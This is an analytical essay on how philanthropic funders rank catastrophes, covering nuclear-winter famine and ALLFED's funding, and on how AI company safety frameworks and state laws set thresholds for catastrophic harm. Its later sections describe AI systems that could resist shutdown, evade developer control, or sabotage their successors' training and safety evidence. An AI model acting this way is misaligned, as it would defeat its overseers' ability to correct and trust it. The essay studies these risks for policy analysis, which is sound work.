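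A present-generation funder could support this work, since persuading a small number of scientists not to build something may be cheap. But at equal cost, and on the assumptions used earlier for a catastrophe that kills 2 billion people, such a funder should put mirror bacteria ahead of a pandemic of that size only if a mirror-bacteria disaster that kills everyone is at least a quarter as likely as the pandemic. A longtermist should do so even if it is only one eighty-fourth as likely. Snyder-Beattie believes that recent efforts have dramatically reduced the chance that well-intentioned scientists will create mirror bacteria, but the programme is still asking for more work on them.

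## Food, shelter and recovery after a catastrophe: who pays for resilience

Resilience work prepares for how the survivors of a catastrophe will eat, drink and keep warm. It is a good test of a funder's moral view, because much of it would save billions of living people in disasters that few experts expect to end in extinction. A funder that had shifted its reasons towards helping people alive today should want more of it, but in 2025 the best-known organisation in the field lost half its budget.

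### Famine after a nuclear war

The main example is nuclear winter. Sunlight would heat some of the soot from burning cities until it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. It could stay there for years, cooling the land and ruining harvests far from any target.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They simulated how six quantities of soot would affect the climate and, in turn, crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped. In their scenario for a war between the United States and Russia, which involves 150 million tonnes of soot, more than 5 billion people would starve within about two years, close to Rodriguez's figure of 5.5 billion. Their scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan involve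 5 to 47 million tonnes and leave between 250 million and 2.5 billion people without food.

Other researchers doubt that so much soot would get high enough. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to last, so the global climate changed little. Robock and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with far less to burn than a dense city. The two groups disagree mainly about how much would catch fire and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody can test with a full-scale experiment.

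The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small non-profit that plans for such famines, expects much less than 150 million tonnes of soot. Its median forecast for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia is about 30 million tonnes, which would cut harvests by about 35%. Damage to industry, and the resulting shortages of supplies such as fertiliser and fuel, would cut them by roughly another 20%. If that 20% comes off the remaining harvest, about half the original harvest would be lost. Xia and colleagues estimate 1.4 billion deaths from 27 million tonnes of soot and 2.1 billion from 37 million, though they leave out the industrial damage. By ALLFED's forecast, the figure of 5 billion deaths is therefore a severe case, even though the organisation has good reason to stress the danger.

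Events other than nuclear war could also cause a global food failure. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts that give each of three events a probability above 10% this century: a nuclear war, an eruption large enough to change the climate, and a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is above 27%. Not every such event would cause a famine as large as a nuclear winter would.

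A famine that kills 5 billion people is as deadly as the catastrophe Shulman and Thornley priced, so the same comparison between moral views applies. Extinction is 67 times as bad as the famine on the longtermist count, but 1.6 times as bad if only present lives count.

### What ALLFED proposes

David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017. A large share of crops goes to animal feed and some to fuel, and under some of ALLFED's proposals a government could send those crops to people instead. Other proposals would produce more food in the cold and dark. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which switching to cold-tolerant crops in the right places roughly doubles world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Seaweed farms could supply food and animal feed. Factories could also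 make fats and microbial protein from carbon dioxide, but these methods need a great deal of energy.

ALLFED researchers concluded in an earlier modelling paper that such foods, if deployed effectively, appear sufficient to meet the world's energy and macronutrient needs even after an abrupt loss of sunlight. Much depends on deployment, and ALLFED accepts that the policies and economics still need work. Its model can't show whether countries would share food in the year after a nuclear war.

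The organisation also prepares for the loss of electricity and industry. Its studies cover how to generate power with a car running on wood gas and how to turn a household oven into a wood-burning stove. In another study's scenario, deep frost after a severe nuclear winter cuts off piped water for more than 2 billion people. Few of these measures would help much against an event that killed everyone.

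### Is it good value?

On saving present lives, ALLFED cites its own peer-reviewed analyses, which find resilience work likely to be more cost-effective than the charities GiveWell recommends. Outside estimates vary. CEARCH, a research group that evaluates charitable causes, estimates that campaigns for better government policy are about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell charity. Vasco Grilo guesses that resilience is within the same order of magnitude as GiveWell's top charities. A reader who commented on Denkenberger's *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025) had calculated 4.08 times for policy campaigns.

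If bed nets save a life for about $5,000, the figure given earlier, work that is 30 times as cost-effective saves one for about $170, and work that is four times as cost-effective saves one for about $1,200. ALLFED chose which evaluations to list, so they may make its work look better than it is. Still, a donor who counts only living people would have good reason to consider this work.

The estimates for the long-term future are much less certain. *Long term cost effectiveness of resilient foods*, a paper by ALLFED authors, reports about 99% confidence that, at the current margin, money for resilient foods does more good than money for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. For the hundred-millionth dollar, confidence is 86% in one version of the model and 95% in another. The result reversed only when the researchers set the three to five most important inputs to pessimistic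 values at once. They add that uncertainty about the model itself significantly reduces their overall confidence.

Marie Buhl of the research group Rethink Priorities roughly estimated that a project to demonstrate that food production could scale up quickly in a nuclear winter would cost $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. That is better than the $500 million her group uses as a bar, but her 70% confidence interval runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, a factor of more than 1,000. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed several longtermist organisations, disagreed strongly with ALLFED's estimates of cost overruns and of how much its work would help if governments used it, but he found the case for having some organisation in the area relatively solid.

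All these long-term figures depend on Beckstead's question of how likely a famine is to end civilisation for good. Denkenberger's appeal says food failure could be a "secondary disaster" that collapses civilisation after the first one. He asks donors to give both to save lives and to protect the future.

### ALLFED's money

For several years most of ALLFED's money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on global catastrophic risks and humanity's long-term resilience. According to the EA Forum's *ALLFED* entry, SFF had given ALLFED nearly $1.3 million by June 2022. The table shows the income and spending of the ALLFED Institute, ALLFED's American charity, from US tax filings. The 2022 figure comes from Cause IQ's *Allfed Institute*, the 2023 figures from Lucido Data's *ALLFED Institute* and the 2024 figures from Siviq.

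| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (incomplete) | $380,000 | $0 |
| 2023 | $2.5 million | $861,000 |
| 2024 | $495,000 | $1.02 million |

The 2022 filing is incomplete because ALLFED operated through another charity until the end of that year. The 80% fall between 2023 and 2024 may reflect the timing of grants, since large grants often arrive in one year and pay for several.

The more serious loss followed at the end of 2024, when ALLFED learned that SFF would give it far less than expected because the fund was shifting its priorities to AI safety. Denkenberger asked the public for $800,000 in 2025 to avoid cutting half the budget. The appeal fell short, at least in its main aim, and by November ALLFED had halved its team and programmes. It then said it needed around $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core team and most important projects going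 for a year. A group of donors offered to match gifts up to $20,000.

ALLFED shrank because it could no longer count on the next large grant, not because it was about to run out of cash. It ended 2024 with net assets of about $1.76 million, enough for about 21 months at that year's rate of spending, although donors may have tied part of that money to particular projects.

SFF's other grants that year suggest that the change went well beyond ALLFED. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post, sorts the fund's 89 recommended organisations by cause. AI received about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million total, or 86%, and biosecurity received another 7%. All other global catastrophic risks together received about $161,000, less than 0.5%. The classification relies on a brief look at each organisation's website, so the $161,000 figure could be anywhere from $30,000 to $292,000. The post's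 author has the impression that SFF used to spread its money more widely, including on nuclear war and general resilience, but hadn't analysed earlier years in the same depth.

Coefficient Giving never replaced the lost money. Denkenberger wrote in his appeal that ALLFED had not received a single grant from the funder, then still called Open Philanthropy. Several of the funder's teams had discussed the request and found no fit, without giving a direct reason. Such a grant could come from its general fund, which is separate from the AI and biosecurity funds. The general fund has given more than $400 million across more than 250 grants, according to a March 2026 copy of its web page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, but the total doesn't show how much, if any, paid for food or recovery. In the biosecurity programme, Snyder-Beattie attributes less than 5%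 of the risk to attacks on agriculture, so crop diseases are unlikely to be a priority there.

### Food or refuges?

Refuges are the natural comparison, because they are the main example of what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods. In a hypothetical case, a food plan and a refuge cost the same. The food plan halves the deaths in a famine that would otherwise kill 5 billion people, and cuts the chance of non-recovery from 1% to 0.5%. The refuge lets 10,000 people survive a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, and gives them an even chance of rebuilding civilisation.

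If only present lives count, the food plan saves 2.5 billion people in a famine, 250,000 times as many as the 10,000 the refuge saves in the catastrophe it guards against. If 1,000 billion future lives also count, the food plan is worth 7.5 billion lives and the refuge 500 billion. A longtermist should then prefer the refuge unless the famine is more than 67 times as likely as the other catastrophe.

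These figures overstate the refuge's value because they assume that nobody else would survive. Beckstead examined this assumption in a 2015 paper in the journal *Futures* and doubted that purpose-built refuges would add much in most scenarios. Governments already have bunkers, submarine crews spend months under water, and some communities are very isolated.

Neither food nor refuges seems to have gained money. Food lost much of its largest funder's support, and SFF's $292,000 upper limit for other global risks in 2025 leaves little room for refuges. This fits neither a move towards present-generation reasons, which should have shifted money from refuges to food, nor a stricter longtermism, which should have increased funding for refuges. The respirators and air filters that Snyder-Beattie favours would also protect many more living people than a refuge would.

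### What the pooled funds pay for

Many smaller donors give through pooled funds, whose managers choose the grants. Three of these funds covered global catastrophic risks in general, so their grants show how funders with a broad remit use it.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* appeals to both moral views. It promises to tackle "far-future threats" and to "help protect every human being alive today", and gives special consideration to anything that could curtail humanity's future. Its aims include preventing catastrophes and softening their effects, so food and shelter are within its remit.

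Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants worth $1.68 million. Three are for nuclear risk: $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started, $250,000 for a dialogue between American, Chinese and Russian experts, and $40,000 for backchannel diplomacy. These three make up 41% of the money, and the other 59% went to work on AI, including its overlap with biology and arms control. Nothing went to food, shelter or recovery. The closest grant is the one for research on ending a nuclear war, which also deals with what to do after prevention has failed, but its aim is to stop the fighting.

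A shortage of money doesn't explain the gap. The fund took in $8.25 million in 2025 and still had $7.46 million in early December.

On Ord's figures, dividing money between nuclear war and AI in proportion to existential risk would give nuclear war about 1%. Dividing it by the chance of a disaster that kills billions, as Shulman and Thornley count it, would give nuclear war a third. Founders Pledge's nuclear share of 41% is much nearer the second figure. That is some evidence that the fund's managers care about catastrophes with survivors, but they also have a practical reason. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1–4 million a year in total to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, so a small grant can make a big difference. The fund has also concentrated on conflict between great powers since its launch, so its nuclear grants don't indicate a recent change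 of view.

Founders Pledge's emphasis has moved back and forth in 2026. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports more than $1 million for work on advanced AI, on the grounds that the risks "are no longer hypothetical". Three grants Founders Pledge listed for June and July, together worth $796,000, concern AI policy or testing, and one also covers biosecurity. Three from October, together worth $250,000, concern nuclear escalation, and one also involves AI.

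Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, ran the Emerging Challenges Fund for the general public. The fund was originally called the "Longtermism Fund", according to *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), and had changed its name by November 2023. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page describes the fund's purpose as reducing extreme risks from emerging technologies. A longtermist would also want this, so the new name doesn't necessarily reflect a new moral view. A criterion based on technology leaves little room for work on volcanoes or food.

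The fund's 2024 grants, as listed on the EA Forum, total $1.29 million. Emergency support for European groups working on the EU's AI Act accounts for 57% of that. The only grant clearly about nuclear weapons was $210,000 to promote non-nuclear deterrence, or 16% of the total. Including a $50,000 grant for talks between the United States and China would raise that share to 20%. All six grants in 2025 concerned AI, though one supported American and Chinese discussions of both AI and arms control. The fund paid for no food or recovery work in either year.

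Longview Philanthropy is now closing the fund, which has made more than $3.5 million in grants since 2022. It says that a public fund needs sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors. It still works on nuclear war. It entered 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers and six for AI, and it has a private Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund for donors who give over $100,000. Outside the public fund, it also made the only clear food grant among these funders, paying ALLFED in 2025 to campaign for a rule that would automatically pause American biofuel production during a global food shock.

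EA Funds, which runs donation funds within the effective altruism movement, has narrowed its scope the most. Its Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the fund's remit as broadly longtermist but its recent grants as mostly about AI. The managers are closing the fund because they consider their other work more valuable and because many other funders now support AI safety. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

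The successor will support nuclear and biological work only where it overlaps with AI, because EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities elsewhere and has little expertise of its own. A backup plan for an AI-enabled attack on power grids might therefore have a better chance of funding than a plan to feed people after a nuclear war, which would be unlikely to qualify.

These closures leave some donors without an obvious choice. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, has a Risks and Resilience Fund that relied on the Longview fund and the Long-Term Future Fund to distribute its money. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, of which only Longview's nuclear fund was ready for evaluation. Nuclear policy may soon receive a larger share of these donations simply because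 no other candidate was ready.

### Money for preventing nuclear war

Philanthropists still fund work on nuclear war itself. In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview, the foundation PAX sapiens and Carnegie Corporation of New York set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which pools money for projects too large for one funder. Nearly 500 applicants answered its first call, and the consortium chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million. In April, Carnegie Corporation of New York published the *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), which asked applicants for a plausible link between their work and lower nuclear risk.

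Together with ALLFED's loss, this suggests that funders are still willing to pay to prevent a war that would leave survivors, but much less willing to pay to prepare for its aftermath. Concern for people alive today would support both, so the difference probably has another cause. Diplomats and arms-control experts have had institutions and donors for decades, whereas ALLFED describes itself as the only organisation devoted solely to global food failure.

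### Is AI simply nearer and larger?

Many funders would explain their choices by saying that AI could kill everyone soon, while a nuclear war may not happen this century. This reason works on either moral view. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction in the next five years, and that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of such a war over a century comes to about 0.26% over the same five years.

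| What counts | Expected loss from AI (lives) | Expected loss from nuclear war (lives) | AI is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now only | 400 million | 13 million | 31 |
| Future lives too, with a 1% non-recovery probability after the war | 50 billion | 38 million | 1,300 |
| Future lives too, with a 10% non-recovery probability after the war | 50 billion | 270 million | 190 |

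AI comes first in every row, but a funder also has to ask where an extra dollar would help most. Denkenberger accepts that AI safety should get more money in total than resilience, but argues that resilience gets so little that the next dollar may do as much good there. He puts ALLFED's annual needs at less than 1% of what the effective altruism community spends on AI safety.

Suppose, as a rough rule, that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the risk and inversely proportional to what others already spend. With spending at exactly 100 to one, an extra dollar is worth three times as much in food resilience as in AI safety if only present lives count. If future lives count too, as longtermists hold, it is worth 13 times or twice as much in AI safety, depending on the probability of non-recovery. The pooled funds' choices fit the longtermist result better.

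This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If the chance of extinction from AI within five years is above about 16%, AI safety comes out ahead even on the present-generation count. If the war kills 2 billion people, which is closer to what ALLFED's median forecast implies, food resilience is only just ahead on that count. A larger gap in spending would favour resilience on both counts. The rule also assumes that money reduces the two risks equally well, and nobody knows whether it does. A funder who is very worried about AI in the near future could therefore pass over resilience even if they gave no weight to future generations.

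ALLFED answers that funder too, arguing that AI might raise tensions between nuclear powers, help someone engineer a pandemic, or take down power grids through cyberattacks, and that people would still need food and water in each case. If AI is the likely cause of the next catastrophe, some of the money for AI risk could reasonably go to surviving it. Apart from those for protective equipment and clean air, few of the grants described here reflect that reasoning.

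Donors who openly put living people first have not stepped in either. ALLFED says that some are preoccupied with the gap in global health funding left by cuts at USAID, the American aid agency. According to EA Funds, Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. ALLFED's $400,000 shortfall is 0.04% of the new total. Global health charities can usually cite trials and death records, but there is no evidence that strong for resilience work. The closest item on ALLFED's list is a $100,000 set of experiments that would grow crops in chambers under nuclear-winter conditions, and ALLFED was still seeking the money for it in November 2025.

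## How AI companies and AI laws define catastrophic harm

Funders rarely publish how many deaths a disaster must threaten before they will fund work to prevent it. AI companies and legislatures have been more explicit, because anyone who writes a safety rule has to decide which outcomes it covers. Some current rules cover events that kill about 50 people or more. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many, and it would be about 20 billion times as bad if a trillion future lives also count. Both ratios are so large that the people who chose the 50-death threshold were probably not trying to rank catastrophes.

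### What the companies count

OpenAI published the first version of its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The definition explicitly includes existential risk. In April 2025, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* replaced this with "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new definition does not mention existential risk.

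The change from "many" to "thousands" is only weak evidence that OpenAI was moving towards reasons based on people alive today. The damage figure stayed the same, and "thousands" is more precise than "many" without being clearly lower. OpenAI also said it had set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead removed figures from its definition. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" as a general term for the worst things advanced AI might do, and its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

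These definitions seem more likely to be loose descriptions than statements of the companies' moral views. The two companies' definitions moved in opposite directions in under three years, but both companies kept guarding against much the same dangers, including chemical and biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. They seem to make their real choices when they list the capabilities they will test for.

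Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version refers to severe harm but doesn't set a minimum number of deaths for it. It also covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

### What the laws count

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered "critical harms", broadly meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The causes it listed included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI models that commit serious crimes with little human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

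A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

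New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, setting the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It doesn't use a death toll to decide which risks are systemic.

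OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to satisfy both California and the EU. The risks of severe harm it lists include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI also adopts the EU's four categories. Its definition of loss of control combines the EU's concern, that people might be unable to direct or shut down a model, with California's list of crimes.

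| Issuer and document | Date | Deaths | Damage | Extinction or loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | "Many" people dead or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Existential risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework Version 2 | April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Loss of human control, as a risk of AI self-improvement |
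| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 | $1 billion | Loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 2023 | Thousands, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Models that replicate on their own |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | No number | No number | Existential threats; sabotage by misaligned AI |
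| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | No number | No number | Models that resist direction or shutdown |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Models acting with little human oversight |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Models that evade control |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | June 2025 | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | Models acting without meaningful human intervention |
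| EU code of practice | July 2025 | No number | No number | Loss of control |

OpenAI therefore uses two thresholds. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, its own threshold is at least 40 times the legal one for deaths and 200 times for damage. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own approach and can go beyond the law. Anthropic does not use SB 53's definition in its policy because it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It deals with the legal requirement in separate documents.

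The figure of 50 comes from California's legislature, so it is weak evidence of what either company considers most urgent. If anything, the separate documents suggest that both companies wanted to keep smaller harms from drawing their attention away from larger ones.

The figures don't look like the result of a cost-benefit calculation either. SB 53 treats $1 billion in damage as equivalent to about 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $20 million per person. The lowest numbers that fit OpenAI's wording are $200 billion and 2,000 people, or $100 million per person. Both are above $16.5 million, the top of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life. Weighing deaths against damage as Shulman and Thornley do would have led to a much lower damage figure or a higher number of deaths, especially for OpenAI.

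### From a test to a safeguard

Nobody can test how many people an AI model will kill, so the companies test for capabilities that might lead to mass deaths and decide in advance which safeguards each capability requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the February 2026 post announcing a rewrite of the policy, describes these decisions as if-then commitments, meaning that if a model has a certain capability, the company will take certain precautions.

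Anthropic's rules for chemical and biological weapons set one threshold for known weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2).

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use it. Anthropic responds with safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, and exemptions for trusted users. Staff and outside testers look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Other controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

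Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates includes an October 2024 outline of how these layers would fit together. Access controls would determine what each type of user can do, and classifiers would check requests and replies in real time. Slower monitoring would catch what the classifiers miss. If someone still found a jailbreak, Anthropic would patch it and retrain the classifiers on similar attacks.

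For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a better-equipped attacker: a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To develop a new weapon, such a team would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that specialist through the whole process, from designing the agent to releasing it. Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, so the threshold doesn't rise as more capable models become common.

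If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to cause such a catastrophe with its models. Meeting that standard would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

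In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so the ordinary ASL-3 protections applied but the wider set did not. The finding covers who the model could help and how much, but doesn't establish whether an attack would kill 50 people or 5 million.

Deciding whether a model has reached the next capability level also takes a good deal of judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests as an approximation. Some can help rule a capability out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI therefore also considers expert attempts to misuse the model and, in some cases, expensive outside evaluations. It treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools might bring out more. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

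OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. Company leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

### A change in the CB-2 wording

The CB-2 threshold depends partly on the size of the harm, and Anthropic has lowered the size required. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) applied the threshold to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The later Version 3.4 applies it to weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

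If COVID-19 killed about 20 million people, extinction would kill 400 times as many. The old wording suggested events that might threaten civilisation, while the new wording includes events of a kind that civilisation has already recovered from once. We would expect this change if Anthropic had become more concerned with people alive today.

But Anthropic made the other half of the threshold stricter. Under the old wording, a model only had to "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support, whereas it now has to replace a world-leading specialist. A model could meet the old capability test and fail the new one, so the revision as a whole could make the threshold easier or harder to reach. According to the changelog, Anthropic made the revision in version 3.3, in May 2026, to track the threat model more closely. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas,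 a service that monitors companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called it a clarification, not a change of substance. That seems plausible for the capability test, but it doesn't explain why "far beyond" COVID-19 became "comparable to or worse than".

A larger change came in February, when Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The change weakened Anthropic's commitment to act alone, although *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes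 that the company still promises at least ASL-3 protections at the weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do. The change had no obvious bearing on how Anthropic ranks extinction against smaller disasters.

### Is the smaller harm the real concern?

Some thresholds clearly cover catastrophes from which civilisation could recover. OpenAI has two levels for each type of danger, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI associates this level with a risk of more frequent terrorist attacks using known kinds of weapon. Such attacks might kill thousands, but it is hard to see how most of them could end civilisation. A longtermist would have a reason to prevent them, but would seldom consider this the most urgent task.

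According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could open up unprecedented routes. At the Critical level, a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. OpenAI thinks this could kill millions of people, with few ways for society to protect itself.

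The required response becomes stricter too. OpenAI can keep developing a High model under suitable security, provided it has adequate safeguards before release. For a Critical model, Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company therefore ranks dangers within its framework and puts unprecedented ones well above ordinary attacks. SB 53, by contrast, has a single threshold, so an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everybody both count as catastrophic. This doesn't show that California's legislators thought them equally urgent.

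Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a separate level for biological weapons that could kill everyone. A longtermist would have more reason to want one than someone who counts only people alive today. But OpenAI's most demanding precautions already start at millions of deaths, and Anthropic's at a COVID-scale event. An extra level would matter only if a company was prepared to do more at that point, and it is hard to do more than halt development.

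### Or an early warning of something larger?

Some thresholds don't involve casualties, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model would reach it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold reached if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was plausibly responsible for much of the change, and progress looked likely to accelerate further. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

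OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is similar. One way to reach it is to make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and to keep up that pace for several months.

None of this would kill anyone by itself, but OpenAI worries that new capabilities would appear faster than its staff could check them, and that people might lose control of the system. Anthropic worries that every other danger on its list could develop very quickly. It has also become harder to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

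Anthropic's sabotage threshold is the most direct evidence that a company is guarding against harm far in the future. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive information or equipment. Anthropic is concerned that such a system could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, the system might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe, possibly without harming anyone at the time.

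The threshold doesn't settle which moral view is behind it. A longtermist would choose the word "irreversibly", but people who care only about the present generation would also want to prevent a global catastrophe that might come in their lifetimes. The threshold does show that Anthropic kept the path to a global catastrophe in its threat model while using much nearer events as warning signs.

Which dangers get a threshold also depends on whether they can be tested for. OpenAI has five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure how close a model is to causing it. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way without frontier AI, and either felt immediately or inevitable because there is no feasible way to put it right.

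A very large risk can fail these criteria only because nobody knows how to measure it. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI put AI systems that survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown in a lower "research" category because the threat models for these risks weren't mature enough. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there too, explaining that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A longtermist might well rank both types of risk near the top. Their lower status reflects what OpenAI could test, so the list isn't a ranking of importance.

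Under the last of the five criteria, OpenAI tracks a slow harm only if nobody could feasibly remedy it, which is close to requiring that the catastrophe be unrecoverable. An immediate harm can meet this criterion even if civilisation would recover completely.

### Or as much as a legislature would accept?

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025), a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that talk of extinction can make practical lawmakers wary because it sounds like science fiction. This is one reason they might prefer a low bar for catastrophic harm. A law that targets observable failures doesn't require anyone to decide whether superintelligent AI is likely. People who disagree about the probability of extinction may still agree that an AI trading system should resist manipulation.

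The case of SB 1047 suggests that a group's support for a bill is weak evidence of how it ranks extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A year later its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, which covered harms starting at $500 million in damage. The people involved had probably not stopped worrying about extinction, since the bill also covered far larger disasters and would have required the same companies to take precautions against them.

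There is less evidence that the level of the harm threshold was a political compromise. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security. He did not ask for a higher or lower harm threshold. SB 53 then doubled the damage figure and replaced "mass casualties" with a number, but it also dropped many of SB 1047's obligations, which probably mattered much more to the companies than the definition did.

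GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. If that is right, legislators adopted the general approach, in which developers write down how they will manage catastrophic risks, but set a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths OpenAI uses.

A law also needs a low bar for practical reasons. A regulator can investigate an incident that kills 60 people, fine the developer and make others learn from it, but there would be no regulator after human extinction. Even a legislature concerned only with extinction would therefore need a definition that covers lesser events.

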